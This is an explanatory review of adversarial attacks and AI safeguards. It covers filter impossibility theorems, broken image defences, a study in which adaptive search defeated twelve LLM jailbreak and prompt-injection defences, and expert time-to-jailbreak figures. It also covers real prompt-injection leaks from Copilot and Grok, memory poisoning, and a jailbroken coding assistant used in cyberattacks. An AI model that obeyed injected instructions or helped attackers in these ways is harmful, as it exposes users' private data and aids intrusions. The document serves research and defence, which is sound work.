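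The assumptions also fit real filters badly. A typical filter is a statistical model that scores a prompt and blocks it if the score is too high, without proving anything. It can correctly classify a prompt that nobody could prove harmful and still misclassify an obvious one. Vassilev answers that the theorem covers every AI system because they all rely on computation. They do, but so does a filter that blocks every prompt, and no attack can get past that filter.

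Vassilev extends the proof to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. But that limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so in principle a list could contain every forbidden one, although no computer could store it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more careful argument. It defines an *exact* output filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy such as "never output a program that deletes files when someone runs it", because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

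Under a policy of the second kind, every filter, however well engineered, misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. But the misjudged texts may be a tiny share of what a model produces, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. A filter that makes no errors is possible in principle if outputs have a maximum length.

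They also proved a result that supports the case for limiting what a deceived system can do. If software sees each action of a running program and can stop it, the software can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. It only has to recognise a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do.

Even where an exact filter exists, it may be too slow. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows this with time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker could hide a request in a puzzle that a large model has time to solve but a faster filter does not. Assuming that such puzzles exist, the paper proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. This matters to companies that rely on small, fast filters. But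 the theorem covers only filters that read the prompt, and a company can also check the model's answer or its internal activity after it has solved the puzzle.

None of these theorems shows how hard it is to find a prompt that works. Every password system has a string that opens it, but trying all combinations of 12 lower-case letters at a billion guesses a second would take about three years. Vassilev's advice to keep testing and updating safeguards would be sensible even without the proof.

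The theorems apply equally to all the chatbots that FAR.AI compared in July 2026, but its tests found universal jailbreaks cheaply for some and none for others.

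## Have defences improved?

Defences have improved on average, but skilled attackers who keep trying still get past nearly all of them. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because a defence that passes every test may still fail against a stronger attack. Many published defences looked strong until someone other than their developers tried harder to break them.

### Why weak tests flatter a defence

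In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They gave the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the test would almost certainly not distinguish it from a system that never fails. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find the failure directly.

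A defence's score depends partly on how hard someone tried to break it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a defence that combined several varied networks. Its developers had reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues started from the developers' test code and improved the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy of the defended system |
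|---|---|
| Developers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three tries per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the pictures that were left | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The defence was the same in every row. Its developers had used a reasonable attack but stopped it too early.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

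In many tests, defences look stronger than they are because of gradient masking, which OpenAI's researchers described in their 2017 post. A defence that masks the gradient hides it without fixing the model's errors.

Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest 10 before the image reaches the classifier. Raising a value from 130 to 131 has no effect, because the filter rounds both to 130. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it fails. But attackers are usually allowed to change each value by up to 8, and raising 130 to 138 makes the filter round it to 140. The attacker can still change the classifier's input, and only the standard way of choosing the changes has stopped working.

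Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking in published defences, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the picture through the whole defence, but ignores the rounding when working out which way to change each pixel. The directions are slightly wrong, but they are good enough over many steps.
- Some defences alter the picture at random each time, so the gradient keeps changing. The attacker calculates it for many random versions and follows the average.
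- Some defences pass the picture through a network again and again to clean it, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous along the way. The attacker can search only among pictures that the cleaning leaves unchanged, which removes the cleaning from the calculation.

Masking usually leaves signs. An attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who can't, so if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack is probably failing for a technical reason. Other warning signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds errors the gradient missed, or that allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace it entirely.

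Some researchers began to assume that a defence with none of these five signs was free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so the test can't be conclusive. They were mainly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning when they published the list.

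### Broken defences for images, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried only to detect them. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers.

One method gave a digit classifier an eleventh answer, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the attacks made by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the new classifier directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool the original. An attacker who had to develop the attacks on a separately trained copy still succeeded 98% of the time.

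Another method relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures, which are almost always pure black in that collection. Standard attacks left faint grey there, but an attacker who knew this could leave the edges unchanged. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

Attacks designed for each method defeated all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

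Athalye and colleagues next examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took all nine whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the other two, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under attack, and the team could not push its accuracy below what its developers had claimed.

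In 2019 researchers at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen published guidelines based on these failures. They told developers to assume that attackers know how the defence works, to design new attacks against it, and to release the code and the trained model. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them.

The guidelines also explain how averages can mislead. Two attacks might each fool a classifier on a different half of the pictures. A developer who reports each attack separately can then say that the classifier is 50% accurate under attack, even though an attacker who tries both on every picture would reduce its accuracy to zero.

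Carlini and colleagues warned that a worthless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist. They also discouraged tests against attackers who don't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in 2017 only to show how weak some detectors were, and regretted not making this clear.

Testing did improve. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all tested this way, and got past every one. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply to the first message.

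The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

The table shows five defences from the 2018 and 2020 studies.

| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under a better attack | Tested by |
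|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding each picture at random | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning each picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Blending each picture with others | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

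Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its developers designed it this way to destroy the gradient, and tiny changes to a picture then make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues defeated k-Winners-Take-All by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture.

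Both of these defences made adversarial training worse. The new component weakened the attack the developers used for training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one. The blending defence did little harm but added almost nothing, since the same network scored 42.5% without it.

Developers got much better at testing, but most new defences still failed. Adversarial training was the main exception, and it has since raised robust accuracy on the standard image test by about 30 percentage points. Even so, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for AI systems now in use that handle images and text.

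### Twelve defences for language models, 2025

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations extended the earlier studies of images to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

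Nasr and colleagues thought the testing of defences had become worse than it was in image research ten years earlier. Developers typically tested a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or ran general attack software without adapting it to the defence. A defence could pass by recognising the attacks on the list.

Their own attackers worked in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the best ones to propose more. In one version a language model learned from its scores, and in another a program mutated and recombined successful texts. A third version used gradients, which were less reliable on text. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000.

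The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AgentDojo benchmark, which researchers also use to test CaMeL. The fixed attack is a standard template. The search program could make up to 800 attempts on each task, and the last column gives the median number it needed when it succeeded.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Hijacked by fixed attack | Hijacked by search | Attempts needed |
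|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking text by source (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. PIGuard did best against the search program, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Defences based on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search program succeeded 96% of the time.

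The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the fixed attack had one form and the search had hundreds of attempts. In the tests of filters, the search program also saw the filter's score for each attempt, which a company could keep secret. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether someone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. But most of the defences also added little effort, as the last column shows. Spotlighting raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 14.

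Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have been certain to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is evidence against training, filters and careful prompts as complete defences, but it provides little evidence about limits on what an agent can do. The researchers noted that such limits suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness.

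As a group, people still beat the program. On 29 scenarios that both had attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. But the program had only one run at each scenario, against as many as several hundred people. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

### The argument that nothing has improved

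Rando and colleagues published a version of their essay at ICML 2026, a leading conference, under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the field failed to solve the simple problem of small changes to images, then moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They fear another decade of work will produce little.

Defence is difficult partly because some attackers can change the model itself. An attacker who changes a picture can't alter the classifier, but anyone with an open language model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Defending against retraining means testing changes to the model's weights as well as its input, and there may be a thousand times as many weights as input values.

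Experiments have also become harder to repeat. Companies update their models and filters without saying so, so a researcher who reruns a test a few months later may be testing a different system. If an attack stops working, the defence may have improved, or the company may only have blocked the published example. Measuring how much a defence impairs the system is also harder for a chatbot than for a classifier, which has one task. A chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, and there is no single score for usefulness.

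The paper lists four opposing views and answers each of them:

- The field may look stuck because it has finally taken on the real problem. Small pixel changes were always a simplification, and researchers could have invented an equally artificial version of jailbreaking, such as attacks of a fixed length, but chose not to. Rando and colleagues largely accept the history, but want more of these well-defined problems, because researchers can measure progress on them.
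- Jailbreaks might be easier to stop than adversarial images. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot simply has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, and that attackers can split a request into harmless-looking parts. Some developers look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, but similar detectors for images failed.
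- Layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but think complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly. Security problems in other fields have stayed hidden that way until they did real damage.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues say this may well be true on average, but that worst-case security has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

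The last reply is more moderate than the title, since it allows for some progress. Both the strongest tests and mathematical proofs show that the worst-case performance of image models has also improved on their one narrow problem. The argument is most convincing for language models, which have no comparable measure.

Carlini co-wrote this paper and the 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025 studies above, so the record of broken defences comes largely from one small network of researchers. They usually chose which defences to attack, and those defences might not be typical. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the 2018 study examined every defence at the conference that met its criteria.

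### Average attempts and determined attackers

Nasr's contest shows that a defence can lower the average success rate of attacks and still fail in the worst case. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of contestants' attempts succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% succeeded with it, about a 28-fold reduction. But if 500 people each made one independent attempt with a 0.4% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. In several other comparisons, attempts succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

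Newer models show the same pattern. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but it hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30% of tasks. The search program hijacked GPT-5 Mini on 75% of tasks, but needed a median of 58 attempts instead of 13. GPT-5 Mini on its own was therefore harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence in the table except PIGuard.

The average may be the right measure for a company fighting spam or petty fraud, because most attackers give up quickly, but it is the wrong one for a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon, where a single successful attack could be a disaster.

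### How long experts need

The time an expert needs to break a model is a useful measure between these two. It assumes a determined attacker but still shows whether attacks are getting harder. Britain's AI Security Institute has the best published figures, because it has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort for some kinds of harmful request. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a talk that month that the team broke the older model in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the newer one in more than seven hours (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Both attacks were universal jailbreaks. The UK government's *Inaugural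 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed generally rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

Seven hours is a real improvement, but it is only one working day for a specialist. The team has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the gains are uneven:

- One model took about five hours to break on requests for help with biological weapons, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests.
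- The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours.
- Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because an attacker can remove their safeguards directly.

These differences help explain why reports conflict. A company can truthfully say its new model is very hard to break in the field it tested, while people online post examples of the same model writing abuse.

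Davies credits the gains to companies' deliberate spending on classifiers and extra training, and doubts that more capable models become safe on their own. In a contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, scores on a benchmark of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. This is encouraging because companies can choose to spend more, but a company that neglects its safeguards can't rely on its next model being more robust.

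Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking, and the institute's team gets better with practice. That could hide some progress, because a model that takes seven hours today might have taken last year's team much longer. But the ten-minute figure for the older model came from a known attack, so the 40-fold rise may be partly due to a company blocking that attack.

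### What automated attackers changed in 2026

In 2026 the institute's team broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The earlier seven-hour result may be for a different kind of request, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. The same article describes the team using its own program to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot, left unnamed for safety reasons, that had refused direct requests from people. The chatbot eventually gave instructions for making a biological weapon.

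Programs like this make expert hours a poorer measure of how hard an attack is. An expert might spend an afternoon setting one up and then leave it running overnight, so a defence that adds ten hours of work for a person might add very little for someone with enough computing power. This is a bigger problem for defences that rely on attackers losing patience than for those that ban accounts, because thousands of failed attempts are easy to notice.

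Defenders can use the same programs to test a model before its release. Anthropic's own automated attacker succeeded far less often against Claude Fable 5 than against the earlier Opus 4.8. This is better evidence of progress than a test using a fixed list of old jailbreaks, because the attacker could change its approach when a safeguard stopped it. But Anthropic was testing its own defences, and a stronger attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

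## How much harm do these attacks do in practice?

Criminals fool machine-learning systems every day, mostly by crude methods such as misspelling a word or blurring a logo. There is almost no public evidence that any of them has used the invisible changes common in the research literature. Attacks on AI assistants look more dangerous, because they take few resources and the assistants can read private data. Researchers found several flaws that allow such attacks in popular products in 2026, though the reports name no victims.

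### What an attacker may change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and found none. Yet well over fifty recent papers had assumed roughly this kind of attacker, who is given a random picture and may alter it only slightly. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, had helped make small changes the standard problem.

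They sorted attackers by what they may submit to the model:

| Type of input | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Must alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | May alter a given input freely, as long as its content survives | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
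| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attacks are also easier to defend against if attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the model, because the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Most research assumes the harder case, in which the attacker responds to a finished model.

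In the case of the boxing match, a pirate streams the fight to people who haven't paid, and the website's model shuts down any stream that matches the official broadcast. The pirate needs the model to fail to recognize the stream. The pirate has to start from that broadcast, because viewers want to watch that fight, but they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or footage of a television screen. All of these change the pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model proved to withstand changes of that size would be no safer. Pirates were already using such tricks in 2018.

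Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry's digit classifier, which nobody had managed to break within its own limit of a 0.3 change per pixel. They ignored that limit in the background but left the digit and a thin margin around it unchanged. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got none of them right. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the picture at a random angle and typically took six tries to fool the classifier.

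They also found the field's favourite example, the doctored stop sign, unconvincing. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones.

A defence can even help some attackers. Many of the defences made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which suits anyone who can simply submit ordinary pictures until the model misreads one. Goodfellow disagreed with the other co-authors here, in a passage of the same paper. The number of errors usually matters less, on this view, than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Goodfellow wanted developers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If all mistakes cost the same, a robust model makes fewer of them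 overall only when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

c/(c + r)

where c is the clean accuracy it gives up and r is the robust accuracy it gains. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gives up 5.9 points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary one and gains about 75, so the break-even share is about 7%. A photo-sorting service will hardly ever see that many attacks, but a spam filter might.

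### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, fake websites built to steal passwords. The system checks whether a page imitates the look of a known brand. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and sent them to human analysts.

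The team checked 4,600 of these by eye, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping and 13 showed no logo at all. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

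Apruzzese and colleagues concede that only the attackers could say for certain how they made a page. The study could also have missed subtle attacks, because people looking at screenshots are unlikely to notice a change designed to be invisible, and a page that fooled the system completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. The case study is therefore good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses subtle ones.

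Attackers keep things simple partly because of how commercial systems are built. Someone posting spam on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a model judges the content of the post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, so the attacks that researchers build by querying a model thousands of times would get little useful feedback.

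Researchers also tend to measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. A lone contestant used 608 queries and finished by day 12. The winners had waited to see what others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but they probably still did more than the query count suggests.

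Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals are known to be active. One in five papers included experiments on a real system. Konstantin Berlin, who headed AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

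More recent work has similar findings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks, which often succeed more than 95% of the time in research papers, do less well against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier tests.

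A model's error also does no harm until it affects somebody. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including people who worked with computers, while most participants easily spotted others. A company that wanted to prevent harm would therefore first fix the errors that also fool people, which may not be the ones that a gradient attack finds.

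### Why researchers still study small changes

A safe model must at least resist small changes, as Rando and colleagues argue. An attacker who can crop, blur or redraw a picture can also change it slightly, so a model that fails against small changes can't be safe from that attacker.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best, so gradients mainly save time. If so, a gradient attack shows a defender roughly what a persistent attacker could achieve by guessing. But the phishing pages suggest that real attackers stop searching as soon as something simple works.

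The second defence is that science needs problems with clear answers. Goodfellow and colleagues meant small changes to be a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues objected that it hadn't, since adversarial training protects poorly against other kinds of change. However, progress is hard to measure without an easily scored problem, as jailbreak research shows.

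Whether or not criminals use them, small changes also reveal where a network's judgement differs from a person's, as in the experiments with mislabelled pictures by Ilyas and colleagues. The foldl.me blog post *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research* strongly supports the sceptics on security but accepts adversarial examples as a tool for this kind of pure research. Another post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that people also enjoy the papers because they are funny and confirm comforting beliefs about human superiority.

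Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers either to study realistic attackers or to stop presenting work on small changes to inputs as a contribution to security. They accepted research on such changes when it was done for other purposes.

### Road signs, cars and antivirus software

Researchers have shown that attacks can work on physical objects, though usually against systems they controlled. In 2017 Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They had trained the classifier themselves, and it was not part of any car.

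Later teams tested cars that people could buy. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road surface to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the wrong lane. The following year the security company McAfee stuck a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read the limit as 85 and began to speed up. These results are more worrying than those from 2017 because drivers were already using the software, but both teams staged the tests themselves, choosing the place, the car and the moment, and nobody was hurt. DARPA likewise considers such attacks undemonstrated in military operations.

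Attackers have a much clearer motive to fool malware detectors. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to get most of the malicious files it tried past Cylance, an antivirus product based on machine learning. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed that the method was universal and released a fix within days.

"Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System" describes a similar test of the system that screens Gmail attachments. Gmail uses a small model to identify each file's type, then sends the file to a suitable scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers fooled the model 90% of the time, which could send the file to the wrong scanner. They then worked with Google on a defence, which Google put into use. With the defence, changing even 50 bytes worked only 20% of the time.

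In both cases researchers found the weakness and reported it. Malware authors have been trying to avoid detection since long before antivirus companies adopted machine learning, for example by encrypting each copy of a program differently. Outsiders can't easily tell whether malware authors now target the machine-learning part of antivirus software in particular.

### Assistants that leak

Between January and August 2026 the data-security company Varonis made public three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, each of which let an attacker take a user's data through a specially made link:

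- The first exposed the user's name, location and details from past chats, and kept working after the user had closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had fixed it by the time the report appeared in mid-January.
- The second, SearchLeak, affected the business version and exposed emails and authentication codes, the short codes that people type in to prove who they are. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says that Microsoft patched it.
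- The third, which Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes, took about eight months to fix. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August, according to UNU, the United Nations University. An attacker could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory that remained after the user changed their password.

Accounts differ on which products the third flaw affected. Varonis names only Copilot Personal, the consumer version, while OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Security Arsenal found no confirmed reports that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

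The Grok flaw that became public in the same week was still unfixed. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a user only had to ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared. The user's name, rough location, subscription type and prompts from the conversation could then leak without warning. Adversa AI, a security company, told xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the first report. Adversa AI published the flaw to warn others but withheld the working attack text.

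xAI had dealt with an earlier leak in much the same way. In December 2024 the security blog Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* described a method that exposed chat messages and IP addresses, and had worked on three Grok users who agreed to take part. xAI closed the report, saying that the flaw had no practical impact.

In July 2026 four research teams published four different ways of attacking AI systems within ten days. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* summarises them from an article in The Next Web:

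- Manifold Security found that another company's browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser, act without the user's real consent. The assistant could reach the user's email, documents and calendar.
- A second team showed that a single email could place false instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they would affect later tasks.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues found that fewer than ten malicious examples could train a model to write insecure code while it otherwise seemed to work normally.
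- PromptArmor found that the connectors linking assistants to outside services often gain new functions without the user's approval.

Only the first two resemble prompt injection, since the third is data poisoning and the fourth is a weakness in how companies manage software. Vedomosti's summary mentions no victims or fixes.

The clearest case of real damage involves a jailbreak. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding assistant into helping them attack about 30 organisations. The hackers broke into a small number of these, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found. They would presumably have attacked some of the organisations anyway, so the jailbreak's added harm comes from extra speed and scale, and is hard to measure.

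### Why private data raised the stakes

Fooling a classifier gets an attacker whatever the wrong label allows, such as the delivery of one spam message. An attacker who controls an assistant, even for a few seconds, can read whatever its user has connected to it. Security Arsenal points out that an intruder would otherwise have to break into the user's computer to get the same material.

Sceptics argued in 2018 and 2022 that attackers would ignore adversarial examples because simpler methods worked. This argument doesn't apply to assistants, because a prompt injection is itself a simple method. The attacker needs no gradients and no copy of the model, and one prepared web page can work on every user who asks an assistant to read it. Phishing has to fool each person, whereas the user in the Grok demonstration did nothing unwise. Gilmer and colleagues were still right that invisibility matters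 little.

Stolen data can also lead to further theft. Someone who steals an authentication code from an inbox may be able to log in to another account before the code expires. An agent that writes code or makes payments has even more valuable permissions.

### What the counts miss

No public count comes close to measuring the harm. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2020 the consulting firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Nothing in the database suggested a share close to that.

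Some newer records overstate the harm instead. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) comes from a monitor that uses AI to sort news reports into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might. It labels Adversa AI's demonstration an incident and calls the harm "actual and ongoing". It also lists passwords among the stolen data, although Adversa AI's own account does not. The OECD entry on SearchLeak also describes that flaw as having directly caused harm, so a tally of these entries would count researchers' tests as thefts.

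Catalogues of software flaws have improved since 2021, when Dickson found nothing about adversarial attacks in the main American database. SearchLeak received a number in the standard catalogue, and UNU also gives one for CoSnitch, although Security Arsenal wrote that none had been published. But a catalogue records that a flaw existed, not whether anyone exploited it. A flaw may never get an entry if the company refuses to recognise it, as xAI did in 2024.

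Victims may also not notice an attack. An assistant that leaks data is using access that its owner gave it, so the theft can look like ordinary activity. Adversa AI warns that unless a company records every action its agents take, it can't work out afterwards what an agent had read before it acted. Losses that are discovered may be recorded as something else. Draganovic and colleagues cite the FBI's finding that phishing is the leading form of cybercrime, but a total for phishing doesn't show how many of the pages fooled a classifier.

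These gaps matter less for image attacks than for data theft through an assistant. Image attacks have been public for more than a decade, free software can carry them out, and a crime such as a crash caused by a doctored road sign would leave physical evidence. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that few people have tried. Data theft through an assistant may leave no visible trace, and widely used assistants with access to private files are only a few years old, so the lack of confirmed victims is much less reassuring.
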